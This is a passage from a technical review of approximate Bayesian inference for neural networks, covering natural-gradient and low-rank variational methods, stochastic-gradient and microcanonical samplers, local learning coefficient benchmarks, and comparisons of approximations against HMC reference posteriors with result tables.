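| Mean-field Gaussian | −3.02 | 1.15 | 0.80 ± 0.41 |
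| Full-covariance Gaussian | −2.80 | 0.93 | 0.85 ± 0.35 |
| Mean-field and its mirror image | −2.33 | 0.46 | 0.80 ± 0.41 |
| w1 from the prior, w2 exact given w1 | −2.20 | 0.33 | 0.69 ± 0.40 |
| Exact posterior | −1.87 | 0 | 0.84 ± 0.33 |

The approximation that keeps w1 at its prior has the smallest divergence of the four but the worst mean slope. Much of a Gaussian's divergence comes from a missing copy, which doesn't affect predictions. Keeping w1 at its prior avoids that divergence but draws too many values near zero, where the slope is small. A smaller divergence in weight space therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions.

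### Amortised, natural-gradient and low-rank methods

Rochussen and Fortuin's second network also allows amortised inference, in which one long training run replaces a separate optimisation for each dataset. Once they had trained it on 50,000 synthetic datasets, it could produce an approximate posterior for a new dataset directly. It can process a large dataset in batches without changing the approximate posterior. Amortisation saves computation only when there are many related datasets and one fixed architecture, and the computation scales poorly with width.

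Natural-gradient methods keep the mean-field family but change how the optimiser moves through it. They scale each step by the current variances, which for a Gaussian leads to updates much like Newton's method. With U for the negative log posterior and r for a small averaging rate, each weight's precision (the inverse of its variance) and mean change as follows:

precision ← (1 − r)·precision + r·E_q[∂²U/∂w²]

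mean ← mean − step size · E_q[∂U/∂w] / precision

The updates stop when the precision equals the average curvature and the average gradient is zero. In the two-weight network, this gives the solution found above, with precision 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10. Natural gradients therefore lead to the same mean-field optimum, though they can reach it faster.

The methods differ in how they estimate the curvature. VOGN (variational online Gauss-Newton) uses the squared gradients of individual examples. IVON (improved variational online Newton) multiplies the gradient by the random perturbation of the weights and divides by the variance, which on average gives the second derivative. It needs no per-example gradients, so a step takes about as much computation as a step of Adam, the standard optimiser. Shen, Daheim and colleagues introduced IVON in 2024 and used it to train GPT-2 and large image classifiers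 from scratch.

Farquhar and colleagues compare published results for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. VOGN reached 67.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.029, while a related method with Kronecker-factored correlations reached 66.4% and 0.080. Adding correlations thus brought no benefit at this scale, though test scores do not measure how close either method came to the posterior.

Low-rank methods reduce the number of variational parameters. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each m × n weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns, and apply mean-field VI to the entries of A and B. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer with r = 10, this replaces a million uncertain weights with 20,000. Entries of W that share factors become correlated, as the slopes did in the two-input example. With r = m = n = 1, the layer is the two-weight network, so the posterior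 being approximated has the same mirror-image peaks and curved ridges.

Toure and Stephens prove that all the probability then lies on matrices of rank r or less, which have zero volume among all matrices. The KL divergence from this distribution to an ordinary posterior over W is therefore infinite. The method is better understood as VI for a different model whose prior also allows only low-rank matrices. Toure and Stephens also bound the increase in loss from this restriction by the size of the singular values it discards, so the increase is small if the singular values of the full matrix fall off quickly.

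They tested the method on multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers. It often beat full-rank mean-field VI and was competitive with an ensemble of five networks while using up to 33 times fewer parameters, although the ensembles could have better likelihood on data like the training set. Their objective multiplies the divergence from the prior by an adjustable factor β. Setting β below 1 has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power 1/β, so the approximation is then fitted to a sharper distribution than the posterior. Coker and colleagues suggest that this down-weighting improves results in practice because it offsets the pull towards the prior in wide mean-field networks.

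## Cheaper samplers: minibatches, uncorrected steps and many short chains

Markov chain samplers do not assume the posterior is Gaussian or belongs to any other fixed family, but full-batch HMC needs too much computation for most networks. Faster samplers estimate the gradient from a small batch of data and skip the accept-reject step, and recent ones also start from networks already fitted by ordinary training. When Millard and colleagues used batches of 500 images throughout their particle sampler, the run on handwritten digits took under eight minutes instead of about three hours, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.6%.

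### Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, takes the same noisy gradient steps as Langevin Monte Carlo but estimates the gradient from a batch of B of the N training examples:

g(w) = −∇log p(w) − (N/B) Σ ∇log p(y_i | x_i, w)

w ← w − η·g(w) + √(2η) × standard normal noise

The sum runs over the batch, the factor N/B makes the estimate correct on average, and η is the step size. Without the noise term, the update is ordinary minibatch training with weight decay. The noise keeps the weights moving around a peak instead of letting them settle on it.

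Chen, Fox and Guestrin added momentum in 2014. Their method, stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), updates a momentum p and then moves the weights:

p ← (1 − α)p − η·g(w) + √(2αη) × standard normal noise

w ← w + p

The friction α removes a fraction of the momentum at every step. Ordinary HMC does not need friction, but here errors in the minibatch gradient keep adding energy to the particle, which would build up without friction. With α = 1 the method reduces to SGLD, and with α = 0.1 the particle keeps its direction for about ten steps.

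### Gradient noise and step-size error

SGLD samples from a slightly wrong distribution for two reasons. Its steps have finite length, with no accept-reject step to correct the resulting error, and its gradients contain sampling noise on top of the noise that the update adds deliberately. A Gaussian target shows the size of each effect. If the target has curvature a (and so variance 1/a) and the gradient noise has variance v, the chain settles at

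variance = (1/a) · (1 + ηv/2) / (1 − ηa/2)

The denominator contains the step-size error, and the numerator contains the effect of gradient noise. Both widen the distribution.

Replacing the two-weight network's single observation with 100 observations at x = 1 that average 1 and have noise variance 10 leaves the posterior unchanged but allows the data to be split into batches. At a peak, the curvature across the ridge is 18. With η = 0.01 and the full dataset, the chain's variance in that direction is 10% too large. With batches of 10, the gradient noise in that direction has variance 180, and the chain's variance is 2.1 times the correct value. Reducing η to 0.001 with the same batch size lowers the excess to 10%, but the chain then needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance.

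In this example, gradient noise has about N/B times the effect of the step-size error. The same ratio holds at a peak whenever the model's noise level matches the data and the likelihood supplies most of the curvature. With N = 50,000 images and batches of B = 200, the ratio would be 250. For plain SGLD, skipping the accept-reject step is therefore often a smaller problem than gradient noise.

Momentum does not remove the effect of gradient noise. With low friction, the factor 1 + ηv/2 becomes roughly 1 + ηv/(2α), so α = 0.1 makes the excess over 1 ten times larger at the same η. The weights also drift about ten times faster, so the trade-off between speed and bias stays about the same.

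Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the bias by changing the order of the batches. They divide the dataset into batches, use each one once, and then go through them again in reverse. Suppose there are two batches, whose gradients are wrong by δ and −δ, and each step has length ε. In the order first, second, second, first, the momentum errors after the four steps are −εδ, 0, εδ and 0. These add −ε²δ and then ε²δ to the position, which cancel. Going through the batches twice in the same order would leave a position error of −2ε²δ.

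They combine this ordering with a more accurate way of simulating Langevin motion, which solves the friction and random noise exactly for half a step, applies the gradient, and then repeats the exact solution for another half-step. For targets with a single, well-behaved peak, they prove that the bias shrinks as the square of the step size ε. With independently drawn batches, it shrinks only in proportion to ε. In a one-dimensional test, drawing batches without replacement worked about as well as reversing their order.

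Paulin and colleagues also measured how much the accept-reject step limits the step size, using a classifier with no hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. A corrected sampler needed a step size of 0.00001 to accept 84% of its proposals. Their uncorrected sampler gave essentially the same calibration at 0.001, which is 100 times larger. Sommer and Rügamer similarly think that, for neural networks, poor starting points and too few samples usually cause more error than finite steps, provided the steps are small enough. The Fashion-MNIST result supports this, but that classifier's posterior has only one peak and no curved ridges.

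### Cyclical step sizes and preconditioning

A small step size reduces bias but makes it harder for the chain to leave the region where it started. Zhang and colleagues proposed cyclical step sizes in 2020 to get round this. Within a cycle of K steps, the step size falls from η₀ to zero:

η_k = (η₀/2)·(1 + cos(πk/K))

The chain explores while the steps are large, and the user collects samples only near the end of each cycle, when the steps are small. Then the step size jumps back to η₀ and the next cycle begins. The bias from the large steps affects which region the chain ends up in, so the fraction of cycles that end in a region need not match that region's posterior probability.

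Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The version based on the optimiser RMSProp keeps a running average v_i of each weight's squared gradient:

v_i ← b·v_i + (1 − b)·g_i²

η_i = η / (√v_i + a)

Here b is close to one and a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sampler uses η_i for both the gradient step and the noise. At the point (2, 0.45) on the ridge of the two-weight posterior, the gradient noise is over four times larger for w2 than for w1, so w2 gets much smaller steps. At the balanced peaks, both weights get the same step size, even though the posterior is three times narrower across the ridge than along it. The ridge runs diagonally there, so a separate step size for each weight cannot correct for the difference in width.

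If the step size depends on the weights, the update also needs a correction term with the step size's derivatives. Most implementations omit it because it requires too much computation. With a single weight and very small steps, the uncorrected chain has a density proportional to the posterior density divided by the local step size, so it spends too much time where the steps are small, which for RMSProp is where the gradients are steep.

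### Short chains from trained networks

A chain that starts from random weights can spend most of its time reaching weights that fit the data. Bayesian deep ensembles, which Sommer and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this by training several networks in the ordinary way and starting a short NUTS chain from each. Training finds several regions of weights that fit the data, and the chains then explore them. Predictions average over the samples from all the chains.

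NUTS still dominated the run time, so in 2025 Sommer and colleagues replaced it with microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo. In this sampler the particle moves at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. If u is the direction and d is the number of weights,

dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ)·(∇log p(w | D)/(d − 1) dt + noise)

The factor I − uuᵀ removes the component along the current direction, so the speed stays constant. At (0.9, 0.9) in the two-weight network, the gradient of the log posterior is (0.81, 0.81). If a particle is moving purely in the w1 direction, only the w2 component of the gradient acts on it, turning it towards the peak. With exact simulation, the posterior is the stationary distribution whatever the size of the noise, and the method needs no friction.

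The full procedure, called a microcanonical Langevin ensemble (MILE), runs each chain for 60,000 steps. The first 50,000 are for burn-in and tuning, and the remaining 10,000 are thinned to 1,000 or 100 samples. Each step takes two gradient evaluations on the full dataset, so each chain takes 120,000. The NUTS chains often reached their limit of 1,024 evaluations per iteration, for a total of about 1.1 million. MILE has no accept-reject step and controls its step size by monitoring the error in total energy. It allows larger errors at first and smaller ones later, so each chain goes through roughly one cycle of the kind that Zhang and colleagues repeat.

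Sommer and colleagues compared the methods using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The score below is the average log predictive density on held-out data, where higher is better. The sampling times are in addition to the training time:

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | NUTS chains | MILE | Training (min) | NUTS sampling (min) | MILE sampling (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
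| Bike sharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 |
| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

On the Airfoil data, MILE gave the observed outcomes about 1.8 times the density that the deep ensemble did, as a geometric average. Some of this gain may come from the chains finding weights that fit better than the trained ones, rather than from better uncertainty estimates, because MILE also reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.309 to 0.206.

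The gains were smaller on larger classification networks. On Fashion-MNIST, using a network with 61,706 weights, MILE scored −0.216 and the deep ensemble −0.227. A single chain scored −0.225, compared with −0.361 for a single trained network, so exploring around one solution helped about as much as averaging several solutions. For one of the three networks used on film reviews, MILE and the deep ensemble both scored −0.544.

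### Minibatch versions

MILE uses the full dataset at every step, which limits it to fairly small problems. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, replaced the deliberate noise with minibatch noise. They prove that, in continuous time, this leaves the posterior unchanged if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise is uneven, as minibatch noise usually is, the stationary distribution is wrong. In the two-weight example, the minibatch noise is zero along the ridge at each peak.

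Their remedy is to rescale each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. They tested it by adding artificial noise to the gradients of known ten-dimensional distributions. The table gives the results for a Gaussian that is much wider in some directions than in others. The error is the squared error in the average of a squared coordinate, divided by that squared coordinate's variance:

| Gradient noise | SGLD | SGHMC | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, rescaled |
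|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Different for each coordinate | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Correlated between coordinates | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Varying with position | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

With full, noise-free gradients the error was 0.0001. For a coordinate with mean zero, an error of 0.19 means the sampled variance is wrong by about 60%, and 0.055 means about 33%. Rescaling greatly reduces the error but leaves a substantial bias, even on a ten-dimensional Gaussian. The rescaled sampler also omits the correction for step sizes that vary with position.

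Paulin and colleagues also use trained starts, but they change the target distribution. They average the weights over the last few passes of training to get w*. Each chain samples from the posterior multiplied by a Gaussian centred on w*, usually with a standard deviation of 0.14 per weight. This Gaussian is meant to give each chain's target a single, well-behaved peak, so that the theory applies and the chain mixes quickly. Four chains started near the same w* gave R-hat values close to 1 for the training loss, but this shows mixing only on the localised target.

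Localising the target can greatly reduce the uncertainty. A weight that the data do not constrain has a standard deviation of 1 under their prior but only 0.14 under the localised distribution. At a peak of the two-weight posterior, the localising Gaussian adds 50 to the curvature in every direction, which reduces the standard deviation of the slope from its exact value of 0.33 to about 0.16. The effect would be smaller in directions that the data determine much more precisely.

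Their largest experiment used a convolutional network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 30 passes through the data and sampled for 60:

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 87.3% | 0.548 | 0.0150 |
| Averaged weights | 89.4% | 0.562 | 0.0138 |
| Sampler | 89.8% | 0.309 | 0.0054 |

These are averages over four runs, each with a single starting point. The improvement in likelihood is large, but the table compares an average over many sampled networks with individual networks, not with an ensemble. Paulin and colleagues compared ensembles of the same size on three smaller image tasks, where sampling gave small gains in accuracy and larger gains in calibration. For one task, they expanded 5,217 chest X-rays to 47,400 images by rotating, shifting and cropping them, then trained on the larger set. Treating these images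 as independent data means that each original counts about nine times, which makes the target sharper than the ordinary posterior.

### The case that sampling is now affordable

In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as optimisation, and that researchers should prefer it to Laplace and variational approximations. They say that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training, but now takes about the same time once a chain has a good starting point. They support this with results from several groups:

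| Network | Weights | Baseline | Result for baseline | Result for sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Log predictive density −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Log predictive density −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights | Negative log-likelihood 0.56 | 0.31 |
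| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion sampled | Ordinary training | Score for detecting unfamiliar text 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the Llama 3 experiment, Duffield and colleagues sampled less than 3% of the model's weights. This improved detection of unfamiliar text but raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. In a separate comparison on the Airfoil data, one NUTS chain started from a trained network matched a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

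The claim about computation is roughly right for producing the samples. Across the six regression datasets in the 2025 comparison, MILE's sampling time ranged from 0.95 to 4 times the training time. The 73-million-weight network needed twice as many passes for sampling as for training, but its total of 90 passes is still far below the 60 million in the HMC run. Prediction, however, requires a separate pass through the network for every stored sample. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with one network, and they call for methods that compress the samples into a smaller set.

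It is much less clear that the samples represent the posterior. All the results in the table are predictive scores, and a sampler can improve those by exploring only a small area around each trained network, without drawing from the right distribution. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks, and they describe sampling as an approximate method too. They also note that the sampling path remains local in high dimensions. A short chain therefore depends heavily on where training placed it, and localised chains are designed to stay near that point.

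Weighting all chains equally adds a further error. If chains cannot cross between regions, as in the earlier ReLU example, each region counts in proportion to the number of chains that start there. That number depends on the initial weights and the optimiser, and nothing makes it match the region's posterior probability. Running more chains reduces the random variation in the estimate but does not remove this error.

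Sommer and Rügamer suggest weighting the samples to improve predictions. That could help in practice, but weights chosen for their predictive score would not estimate the probability in each region. Estimating that probability would require the evidence for each region, which these samplers do not provide.

### A benchmark for local sampling

If the chains explore only locally, we can still check whether they do so correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark uses deep linear networks, where the local learning coefficient λ is known. This coefficient is the exponent that describes how volume shrinks around a minimum, and the benchmark tests whether a sampler started at the minimum recovers it.

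The estimate comes from the average loss of the samples. Because the volume near the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where ε is the excess loss, the density of that excess is proportional to ε^(λ−1). A sampler that targets exp(−nβ × loss) multiplies this by exp(−nβε). The average of ε under the product is λ/(nβ), which gives the estimator

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the minimum)

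Here n is the number of examples and β is one over the temperature. Hitchcock and Hoogland set β = 1/log n with a million examples, so the temperature is about 14. They also add a Gaussian centred on the starting point to keep the chain nearby. The benchmark therefore tests sampling from a flatter, localised version of the posterior.

They compared SGLD, SGHMC, versions of SGLD with RMSProp and Adam preconditioning, and SGNHT, which adjusts its friction automatically. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps with batches of 500, and the estimate used only the last tenth of the steps. The networks ranged from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, with 100 test problems per setting.

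Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. This is likely because the gradients differ greatly in size between weights, so a single step size is too large for some and too small for others. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to impossible values and its loss has large spikes, while Adam's estimates get worse gradually with no clear warning.

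This ranking comes from the most degenerate minima. In another test, on networks of up to about 10,000 weights and including less degenerate minima, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. RMSProp and Adam consistently overestimated λ at the less degenerate points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation. Omitting the correction for varying step sizes may contribute, since it makes the chain spend too long in steep regions, where the loss tends to be higher, but that would not explain why the more degenerate points are less affected. It is unknown whether the pattern continues in larger networks, because computing the exact λ at less degenerate points takes too long.

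The usual convergence theorems do not cover even these linear networks. Most assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly as the weights move away from the minimum. With N layers, the squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for two or more layers the gradient grows too fast. In the two-weight network with equal weights w, a Langevin step with η = 0.01 and no noise changes each weight to

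1.09w − 0.1w³

Starting from w = 5, this gives −7.05, then 27.4, then about −2,000. An accept-reject step would have rejected these moves. But a chain that starts near a peak is extremely unlikely to reach w = 5 at this step size. The theorems fail because of events far from the region being sampled, which may partly explain why local sampling works anyway. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider a proper explanation an open problem.

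Some interpretability researchers want this kind of local sampling because they study one trained network rather than the whole posterior. They have estimated λ repeatedly during the training of language models with up to 100 million weights, looking for changes that coincide with changes in the model's behaviour. They can also follow how a single attention head, a component that controls which earlier words the model uses, develops by varying only its weights. When Hitchcock and Hoogland did this in a small four-layer language model, the estimates followed a consistent course over training at different step sizes with RMSProp, but not with plain SGLD.

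For this purpose, the order of the estimates often matters more than their exact values. On the larger linear networks, RMSProp and Adam ranked pairs of minima correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. But linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy found in other models, and for a language model, no exact λ is available to check the estimates against.

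## Measuring how far an approximation is from the reference

The local learning coefficient describes only the volume around one trained network. With a reference posterior, researchers can make a fuller comparison by measuring how far an approximation's predictions, weights or evidence are from the reference's. Each measure misses some differences, so two measures can rank the same approximations differently.

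### What the measures capture and miss

For classifiers, Izmailov and colleagues used two measures in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. The first is agreement, the share of test inputs for which two methods give the same class the highest probability. It ignores confidence, so if the only classes are "cat" and "dog", two methods that give "cat" probabilities of 51% and 99% agree, while two that give it 51% and 49% disagree.

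The second is the total variation between the predicted class probabilities. For one input it is

½ Σ_j |p_reference(class j) − p_approximation(class j)|

and the reported figure is the average over the test inputs. If the reference gives cat 70% and dog 30%, and the approximation gives 90% and 10%, the total variation is 0.2. This is the same distance that appears in the error bounds for the Laplace approximation, but those bounds apply it to distributions over weights.

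Both measures use predictions already averaged over the posterior, so they don't measure how much the sampled networks disagree. If half the networks are certain that an image shows a cat and the other half are certain that it shows a dog, the average is 50:50. The average is also 50:50 if every network is undecided, so the total variation between the two cases is zero. This matters to anyone who uses disagreement between networks to choose which examples to label next.

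Total variation is less suitable for regression because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Two narrow distributions that do not overlap have a total variation of 1, whether the gap between them is 0.1 or 10. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A common variant, Wasserstein-2, uses the root mean square distance instead of the average, so it gives more weight to errors in the tails. Both versions depend on the units of the output.

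In weight space, the usual measure is the KL divergence that variational inference minimises. It increases when the approximation misses symmetric copies of the same solution. It is infinite for a deep ensemble, because the ensemble puts all its probability on a few exact weight settings.

The last option is to compare estimates of the evidence. This works only for methods that provide such an estimate, which excludes HMC and deep ensembles. An estimate can also be accurate when the approximation has the wrong shape, because the evidence is a single number.

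### The two-weight network under each measure

The exact solution of the two-weight network makes it possible to compute all of these. The two distances in the table are between distributions over the slope, and the divergence is for an approximation that covers one peak:

| | Slope | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | Weight-space divergence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.84 ± 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.154 |
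| Laplace, sampled | 0.68 ± 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.52 | 0.163 |
| Laplace, linearised | 0.90 ± 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.163 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.80 ± 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.049 |

Linearised Laplace is closest to the exact slope distribution by both distances. Sampled Laplace and mean-field VI tie on total variation, but sampled Laplace has nearly twice the Wasserstein distance. This is because it gives 7% probability to negative slopes, compared with about 0.5% for mean-field VI and the exact posterior, and the excess would have to move a long way to match the exact distribution.

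On weight-space divergence, however, mean-field VI does better. The two Laplace rows have the same divergence because they use the same Gaussian over the weights and differ only in how they turn weights into predictions. Laplace does better on the evidence. Its estimate counts both peaks, while the mean-field VI figure is the exponential of its lower bound for one peak. Counting both peaks raises the mean-field VI figure to 0.098, which is still further from 0.154 than the Laplace estimate.

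Agreement cannot distinguish between any of the four rows. If the task were to predict whether the output at x = 1 is positive, the prediction would be "yes" in every row.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues compared seven cheaper methods with their HMC samples for ResNet-20, using the same training images for all of them:

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
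|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

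The first row shows how much the reference itself varies. Two parts of the HMC run differ by 0.074, so even repeatable differences of a few thousandths between methods are weak evidence of how far each method is from the true posterior.

The stochastic-gradient samplers came closest to the reference. The one with a cyclical step size did best, although its total variation distance differed most between runs (a standard deviation of 0.006). These runs were long; the SGLD chain made 10,000 passes through the data, 20 times as many as an ordinary training run.

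Mean-field VI was clearly further from HMC than the deep ensemble was, even though Izmailov and colleagues initialised its means at a trained solution and averaged 50 draws from it. They also write that deep ensembles beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation on this test set, but their own figures put the ensemble further from HMC, at 0.115 against 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC. The ensemble and SGLD are level on agreement. These figures support the weaker claim that a deep ensemble is about as close to HMC as a basic stochastic-gradient sampler.

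Accuracy is only a rough guide to these distances. The preconditioned sampler was a percentage point less accurate than the deep ensemble but slightly closer to HMC in total variation.

### Where Laplace fits in

The comparison does not include a Laplace approximation. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used the same HMC samples and the same kind of network to test a wider set of methods, including last-layer Laplace. A single trained network had the largest total variation from HMC, and the value for last-layer Laplace was only slightly smaller.

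That is not surprising for a method that varies only 650 of about 270,000 weights. Seligmann and colleagues did not test Laplace approximations over all the weights, so we can infer little from the result about linearised predictions from a full-network Laplace approximation, the version that did best in the two-weight example.

Three other methods that explore around a single solution came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble did: iVON, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). iVON is an earlier form of the natural-gradient method IVON. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results. SWAG records the weights at intervals during training and fits a Gaussian to them.

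This seems to conflict with the earlier table, where mean-field VI was further from HMC than the ensemble. iVON fits the same mean-field family, so the family alone cannot explain the difference. The optimiser may matter, and so may the ensemble size. Izmailov and colleagues used 50 networks, whereas Seligmann and colleagues say deep ensembles typically have five to ten.

Seligmann and colleagues fitted each method several times in separate training runs and averaged the results. These averages were consistently closer to HMC than a single fit of the same method, and those for iVON and SWAG were closest of all. They conclude that a good approximation around each solution matters most.

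Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, found a similar benefit from combining dropout with an ensemble. They trained 50 networks with dropout and took one random prediction from each, so prediction required no more computation than with an ordinary ensemble of 50:

| | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Total variation, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-100 | Total variation, CIFAR-100 |
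|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 92.5% | 0.100 | 71.4% | 0.298 |
| Dropout ensemble | 94.1% | 0.080 | 77.2% | 0.222 |

The CIFAR-10 result is almost as close to HMC as the HMC chains are to each other. However, Balabanov and colleagues chose the dropout rate to match the HMC results, not to maximise accuracy. The result therefore shows that a dropout ensemble can imitate HMC when HMC samples are available for tuning. Someone without those samples would have to choose the rate another way and might not get as close.

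Balabanov and colleagues' ordinary ensemble had a total variation of 0.100, compared with 0.115 for the ensemble of the same size in the earlier study. They used the weight decay that the prior implies and did not stop training early. The distance from the posterior therefore depends on how the members are trained as well as on the type of method.

Dropout lost its advantage on the small test problems, which had two input dimensions and a NUTS reference. The ordinary ensemble did better than the dropout ensemble, and a variant that randomly swaps between two trained sets of weights did best overall, improving on the ordinary ensemble by about 10% on average.

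### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

A competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked entrants to match the predictions of HMC, which the organisers ran on hundreds of TPUs. The organisers included Izmailov and Wilson from the CIFAR-10 study. The light track used CIFAR-10, and the extended track added medical images from MedMNIST, retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, and UCI-Gap, a set of regression problems with a gap in the training inputs (NeurIPS, 2021).

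Entrants had to use a prescribed network for each dataset, because a different network would have a different posterior. The CIFAR-10 network was a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier. According to NeurIPS's *Getting Started*, entrants submitted class probabilities for the classification tasks and 1,000 samples from the predictive distribution for each regression input. They could develop their methods against published HMC predictions, but the final evaluation used new networks and datasets, which made it harder to win by tuning a method to one reference.

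The scores used agreement and total variation for classification, and Wasserstein-2 distance for regression. Entrants could use data augmentation even though the HMC sampler did not, but the FAQ, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warned that the goal was to match HMC. Augmentation could therefore make a method's predictions more accurate but lower its score by moving them away from HMC's.

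A team led by Thomas Möllenhoff won both tracks with several runs of an early version of IVON, each giving one Gaussian, averaged with equal weights. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), the paper that introduced the current version of IVON, lists the results of the top three entries and adds the current version:

| Method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | Regression Wasserstein-2 |
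|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: several IVON runs | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 2nd: several SWAG runs, with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| 3rd: sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Current IVON, after the competition | 78.2% | 0.204 | 89.1% | 0.097 | 0.075 |

The ranking changes from column to column. The second-placed entry was slightly closer to the reference than the winner on MedMNIST, while the third-placed entry, a type of deep ensemble, was closer than the second on regression. On CIFAR-10, the second-placed entry did better than the third on agreement but worse on total variation.

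The CIFAR-10 distances are about twice those for ResNet-20, but the two sets are not comparable because their references come from different networks.

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the competition organisers' report, notes that all the winning entries, out of hundreds of submissions, combined several regions of weight space. The organisers take this as evidence that covering several peaks is important. The results fit that view but do not isolate the effect, because the top two entries also modelled the area around each solution. Seligmann and colleagues add that competition entries are often heavily tuned for the task, which limits what they reveal about the underlying methods.

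### Why held-out scores are a poor substitute

Most studies have no reference, so they judge approximations by log-likelihood or calibration on held-out data. These scores also depend on the model and the prior.

An approximation can have a higher average log-likelihood on new observations than the exact posterior. In the two-weight network, suppose the true slope is 0.9, the value that the MAP weights give. Predicting with those weights alone ignores uncertainty about the slope and gives a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and variance 0.1 at x = 1, which is exactly the distribution of new observations. Its average log-likelihood is −0.27. The exact posterior scores about −0.38 because it allows for other slopes, which makes its prediction wider.

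If the true slope is 0.4, the order reverses, and the exact posterior scores about −0.84 compared with −1.52 for the MAP weights. Averaged over the slopes that are plausible under the posterior, the exact posterior scores about 0.2 higher. But a test set comes from only one true function, and adding more test points from that function does not change which method scores higher.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) found the same effect with real approximations in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, which compared ten methods with HMC on small synthetic problems. In one problem, a network with 50 hidden units learned a cubic curve from 80 points, none with inputs between −1 and 1. Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast method that updates a Gaussian over the weights, gave the same mean prediction as HMC but far less uncertainty. Its average test log-likelihood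 was −0.25, better than the −0.42 for HMC.

The curve happened to be smooth across the gap, so the overconfident predictions there were correct. HMC's wider predictions reflected a prior that allowed much more variation than the curve had. Choosing a method by test score would therefore have favored the one that approximated the posterior poorly.

Yao and colleagues then built a problem where the prior suited the data, so that the exact posterior should predict well. The table shows some of the methods. Coverage is the share of test points inside the 95% predictive intervals:

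| Method | Root-mean-square error | Test log-likelihood | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| SGLD | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Black-box alpha | 1.86 | −5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
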